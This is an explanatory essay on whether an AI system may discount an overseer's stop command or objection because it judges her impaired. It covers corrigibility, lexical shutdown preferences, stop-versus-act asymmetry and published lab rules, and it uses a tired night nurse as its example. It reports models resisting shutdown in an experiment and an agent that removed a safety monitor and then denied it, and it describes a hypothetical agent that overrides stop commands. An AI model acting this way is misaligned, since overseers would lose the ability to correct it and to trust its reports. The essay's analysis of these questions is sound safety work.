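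The origin of a belief sometimes counts against it. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes anyone who swallows it believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. If you learn that someone slipped you this pill, and you have no other source for the belief, you should stop relying on it, because the pill would have produced the belief whichever side had won. You haven't learned that Napoleon won, though, and you can settle the question by opening a history book.

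Joyce's example shows that the third step holds only if the cause of the objection would have produced it equally often whether the action was good or bad, which is a likelihood ratio of 1. Many impairments don't meet this condition. The tired nurse from the earlier calculation stops 40 percent of bad doses and 1 percent of good ones, a ratio of 40, compared with 18 for the sound nurse. A system that dismissed the tired nurse's objection because fatigue had affected it would discard stronger evidence than the sound nurse's objection provides.

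Even a ratio of exactly 1 is not enough to support the argument. It only leaves the system with its earlier estimate that 1 dose change in 100 is bad. It is not evidence in favour of the dose, and any other reason for checking is as strong as before.

The case is different when the objector gives a reason that the system can check. Suppose the nurse says that the chart lists the patient's weight as 154 kilograms and that someone must have entered it in pounds. If she is right, he weighs 70 kilograms, and a dose calculated from the chart would be 2.2 times what it should be. The system can have him weighed or look up his last admission. Once it knows his weight, it can tell whether the dose is too large without considering the nurse's state of mind or her qualifications.

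Doubts about a person matter most when her objection rests only on her word. If a system has grounds to distrust an overseer, it has even more reason to ask for something it can check.

Some objections withhold permission and aren't offered as evidence. When the Broadmoor patient refused the amputation, his refusal made the operation impermissible, and he didn't have to show that the surgeon was wrong about the gangrene. A system that treats every "no" as a prediction about outcomes will misunderstand a user who tells it to stop reading her messages, because she may have no view on whether the reading does any harm.

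Under the Act, even a person who lacks capacity keeps some of this standing, because whoever decides for him must consider his wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. In 2015 an English judge had to decide whether doctors could amputate the infected foot of a 73-year-old man who would otherwise soon die. The man had a long history of mental illness and heard angels' voices. The judge found that the man lacked capacity, visited him in hospital to talk to him, and then refused to authorise the operation, largely because the man opposed it so firmly.

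### Answering a person and managing one

The philosopher P. F. Strawson described a related contrast in his 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment". We normally treat other people as participants. We resent their insults, feel grateful for their kindness and argue with them when they are wrong. We can also take what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which a person becomes someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Strawson thought that we may talk or even negotiate with someone we see only in this way, but that we can at most pretend to reason with them.

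He also distinguished two kinds of excuse that people make for each other. If someone stepped on your hand because he hadn't seen it, you drop your resentment of that one act and go on treating him as you did before. Other excuses are about the person, such as that he is only a child or has been under great strain lately. These give us reason to take the objective attitude toward him, at least for a while.

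A system uses the second kind of excuse when it attributes the nurse's command to her shift. This is a good excuse for her tone. If she swears at the doctor on call, the doctor may reasonably attribute it to the hour and forget about it. But Strawson was writing about blame, and whether to resent what someone says is a separate question from whether it is true. Strain can excuse the nurse's shouting without casting doubt on her claim that the patient weighs 70 kilograms.

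Managing people is sometimes right. A delirious patient who keeps pulling at his drip may need someone to hold his hand, and arguing with him about infection would be pointless. But he may also be pulling at it because it hurts, so that person should also check the drip. The objective attitude does harm when it becomes the only one, because nothing the patient says can then count as a reason.

Strawson noticed that people also adopt this attitude towards competent adults, sometimes out of curiosity and sometimes to escape the strains of involvement. He thought people couldn't keep it up for long, but an AI system may be able to. If a developer trains it to calm users and measures only how calm they become, it could manage every user indefinitely, and its politeness would make this hard to notice.

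### Stopping whatever the reason

Even if an objection is worthless as evidence, the system still needs permission to continue, and on the corrigibility view it doesn't have it. Soares and colleagues defined a corrigible system in 2015 as one that cooperates with "what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Under that definition, the creators decide what counts as a correction, so the system must obey a stop command even if it can prove that the person who gave it is exhausted.

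The main argument for such a blunt rule is that the system's opinion of its overseer may come from the same fault the overseer is trying to correct. A machine with a wrong model of people will misjudge both what they want and who is qualified to say what they want. Carey adds that a machine that defers only because it is uncertain would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that no computer could do all the reasoning this would require. He therefore considers the theorems about deferring machines "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

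The harm done by each kind of mistake also matters. In an invented example, an agent receives 1,000 stop commands, of which 900 are well founded and 100 are not. Its designers let it ignore a command if it judges the overseer to be impaired. It usually judges correctly, ignoring 80 of the 100 unfounded commands and only 18 of the 900 well-founded ones. If a needless stop does 1 unit of harm and ignoring a well-founded command does 50, the exception prevents 80 units of harm and causes 900. It would be worth having only if the agent ignored no more than one of the 900 well-founded commands.

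The result reverses if needless stops are just as harmful. If each one causes a loss of 50, the exception prevents 4,000 in losses and still causes 900. The case for obeying every stop command therefore depends on stopping doing little harm, which designers can often arrange but can't always guarantee.

Benavoli and colleagues show how to build the rule into a machine's preferences. If a robot's score for a task includes a penalty for evading shutdown, a valuable enough task will outweigh the penalty. With a penalty of 100, the robot stops when finishing the job is worth 40 but evades shutdown when finishing is worth 150. Benavoli and colleagues instead propose a lexical order, as in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The robot first compares its options by whether they obey the shutdown instruction, and considers the task only to break ties.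 The preference must also depend on what the person has said, or the robot would again have a reason to provoke the button press.

Under this order, no argument can override the stop command, not even a good one. The robot would obey even if stopping at that moment dropped a steel beam on someone.

### Hard cases

Engineers who build heavy machinery have long dealt with emergency stops that can do harm. For example, cutting the power to a crane that lifts scrap with an electromagnet drops the load. The international standard for emergency stops gives the stop function priority over all the machine's other functions, but it lets the designer choose, after studying the machine's dangers, whether to cut the power at once or bring the machine to rest under control first. Anyone within reach may press the button, and the stop takes effect whether or not that person is in a fit state to press it.

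Designers of an AI system can decide in advance what stopping means for each task. For example, a car pulls over, a ventilator hands control to a nurse, and an agent halfway through moving a database finishes or reverses the current step. The system can also give one clear warning, such as that stopping now will cut off a patient's oxygen, and people can require two staff members to confirm the most dangerous stops. All of these exceptions depend on what stopping would do, which people can examine and test beforehand, so none requires the system to diagnose whoever gave the command.

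Designers won't foresee every danger, so a system that follows this rule will eventually stop when it should have carried on, and someone may die as a result. Supporters of the rule have to accept this. Their best defence is that a system free to make its own exceptions would make some of them because it was faulty, and nobody could then stop it.

Someone who has stolen an operator's password isn't an overseer, so a rule about obeying overseers doesn't cover him. But the system usually can't tell at first that the account is stolen, and judging by the person's tone would be guesswork. It can stop at once when told to and check the account afterwards, since a thief usually gains only a pause. He could do more damage by stopping the system repeatedly, or by stopping one that watches for fraud. The remedy for both is to alert someone else and have a backup ready.

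An operator may also be acting under threat. Many burglar alarms accept a second code that switches off the siren, as the robber expects, and silently calls for help. An AI system could offer its operators a similar signal, so that it would still stop when told to but would also call for help.

Given the same facts, a system should be much more cautious about a command to act than a command to stop. A taxi driver should pull over where it is safe if a drunk passenger asks to get out, but shouldn't drive faster because the same passenger demands it. Obeying "stop" usually gives the speaker little power over anyone else, so a system can obey even when it has little reason to trust the speaker, but obeying a command to transfer money or raise a dose lets the speaker use the system's capabilities.

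| What the system suspects | Command to stop | Command to act |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer is drunk or exhausted | Stop, then ask why | Check the content, or ask someone else |
| The account is stolen | Stop, then verify the account | Verify first |
| Someone is threatening the operator | Stop and alert a second person | Hold and alert a second person |

A command worded as "stop" can be an order to make something happen. "Stop the cooling pump" is an order to let something overheat, and "stop blocking this payment" is an order to pay. A system therefore has to classify a command by its effects. That gives it some room to interpret commands in its own favor, which is another reason for people to settle the important cases beforehand.

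### The laboratories' written rules

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its GPT models should behave. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a new section on human oversight requires the model to stay correctable, to make errors and risks visible, and not to get around monitoring, correction or shutdown. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this as a duty of active support. The model should also flag decisions it disagrees with, so it can object to a stop command without ignoring it.

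In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". GPT may consider how a user would see things after more thought, and may tell someone who is about to send an angry email that they could regret it. But it must not treat its prediction of what the person would eventually decide as a decision already made. In the night nurse's case, it must not act as if she had withdrawn her objection just because it predicts that she would after a good night's sleep.

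Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about hard cases. The angry email is one of the easy ones, since the user loses almost nothing by pausing to reconsider. A harder example would be a user in an apparent manic episode who orders an agent to stop delaying her purchases. Her command is worded as an order to stop, but obeying it would mean spending her money, and the model would have to decide whether to treat it as a stop or a payment.

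In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic wrote that it generally favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules". Its highest priority for the model, however, is that it not undermine legitimate human oversight. Claude may object to a shutdown but not resist it. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage saying that when Claude declines a task, it need not give its reasons but must be open about the fact that it isn't helping, which rules out quietly doing half of what someone asked.

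The January version also covers a case similar to a stolen account. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it should withdraw its help and become passive, but it still should not deceive anyone, sabotage anything or resist shutdown. A thief could therefore stop Claude but not make it act, which is the same asymmetry as in the table.

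Both companies have written separate guidance for users who seem unwell. In an earlier version of its *Model Spec* (October 2025), OpenAI extended its rules on self-harm to delusions and mania, and wanted the model to acknowledge people's feelings without affirming false beliefs. Under Anthropic's January version, Claude should refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, even if the business deploying it has restricted what it may discuss. These rules suit someone who believes that the television is sending her messages. But they could do harm if a model applied them to her complaint that it has confused two of her medicines, because it could acknowledge her feelings without checking whether she was right.

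A less prominent rule in the new Model Spec may help more. KIberblick reports that GPT should distinguish what a user has said from what it has inferred, and that inferred preferences may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. A user might mention that she sleeps badly and, two months later, tell the model to stop editing a file. The model may remember the insomnia, but it has only inferred that she is too tired to mean what she says. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that pays bills automatically asks before paying one whose bank details have changed, without having to work out who changed them or why.

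Writing rules for a model doesn't ensure that it follows them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version of its rulebook. A week earlier, the company had said that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Where developers put an instruction can also matter. Benavoli and colleagues note that in the shutdown experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, where it should have carried more authority, than when it was in the user's message.

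### The night nurse's command

The roster shows that the night nurse has worked for fourteen hours, which gives the hospital system good grounds for thinking that she is tired, but much weaker grounds for thinking that tiredness affected this command. She approved three changes earlier in the shift and stopped this one, so she is still distinguishing between changes. Her raised voice isn't evidence for or against tiredness having affected the command.

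The system's information about tired nurses does not show that a tired nurse's objection to a dose is worthless. That would require evidence that nurses in her state stop good and bad doses equally often. Even then, she is at the bedside and might be able to say what is wrong.

The system should therefore leave the pump at its current rate, since she told it not to raise the dose. Switching the pump off would go beyond what she asked and could deprive the patient of a drug he needs. Waiting also gives the system time to ask her what she has seen. If she mentions the patient's weight, it can get him weighed. If she says that he would rather be in some pain than be drowsy when his family comes, it should ask him, because laboratory results can't show what he prefers.

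The nurse may be able to say only that something looks wrong. The system can then ask a second nurse to check the patient and the order, preferably without telling her what the first nurse decided. With the figures used earlier, if the second nurse also objects, the probability of a bad dose rises from about 8 percent to about 45 percent. If she sees nothing wrong, it falls to about 1.4 percent, slightly above the original 1 percent. Both results assume that the nurses judge independently.

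Waiting could be dangerous, for example if the patient's blood pressure is dropping and the higher dose is meant to raise it. The system should then say so and page the doctor immediately, without a long round of questions first. The hospital can decide beforehand how long such a change may wait and who takes over if nobody answers. It shouldn't leave the system to decide this in the moment based on its opinion of the nurse.

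The first nurse may still object even if the weight is right, the pharmacy confirms the order and the second nurse is satisfied. The doctor can then examine the patient, listen to the nurse and order the change. The doctor, who has the authority to overrule the nurse, has set her objection aside for reasons that she can read in the notes and dispute. The system has raised the dose without having to decide whether she was too tired to judge it.
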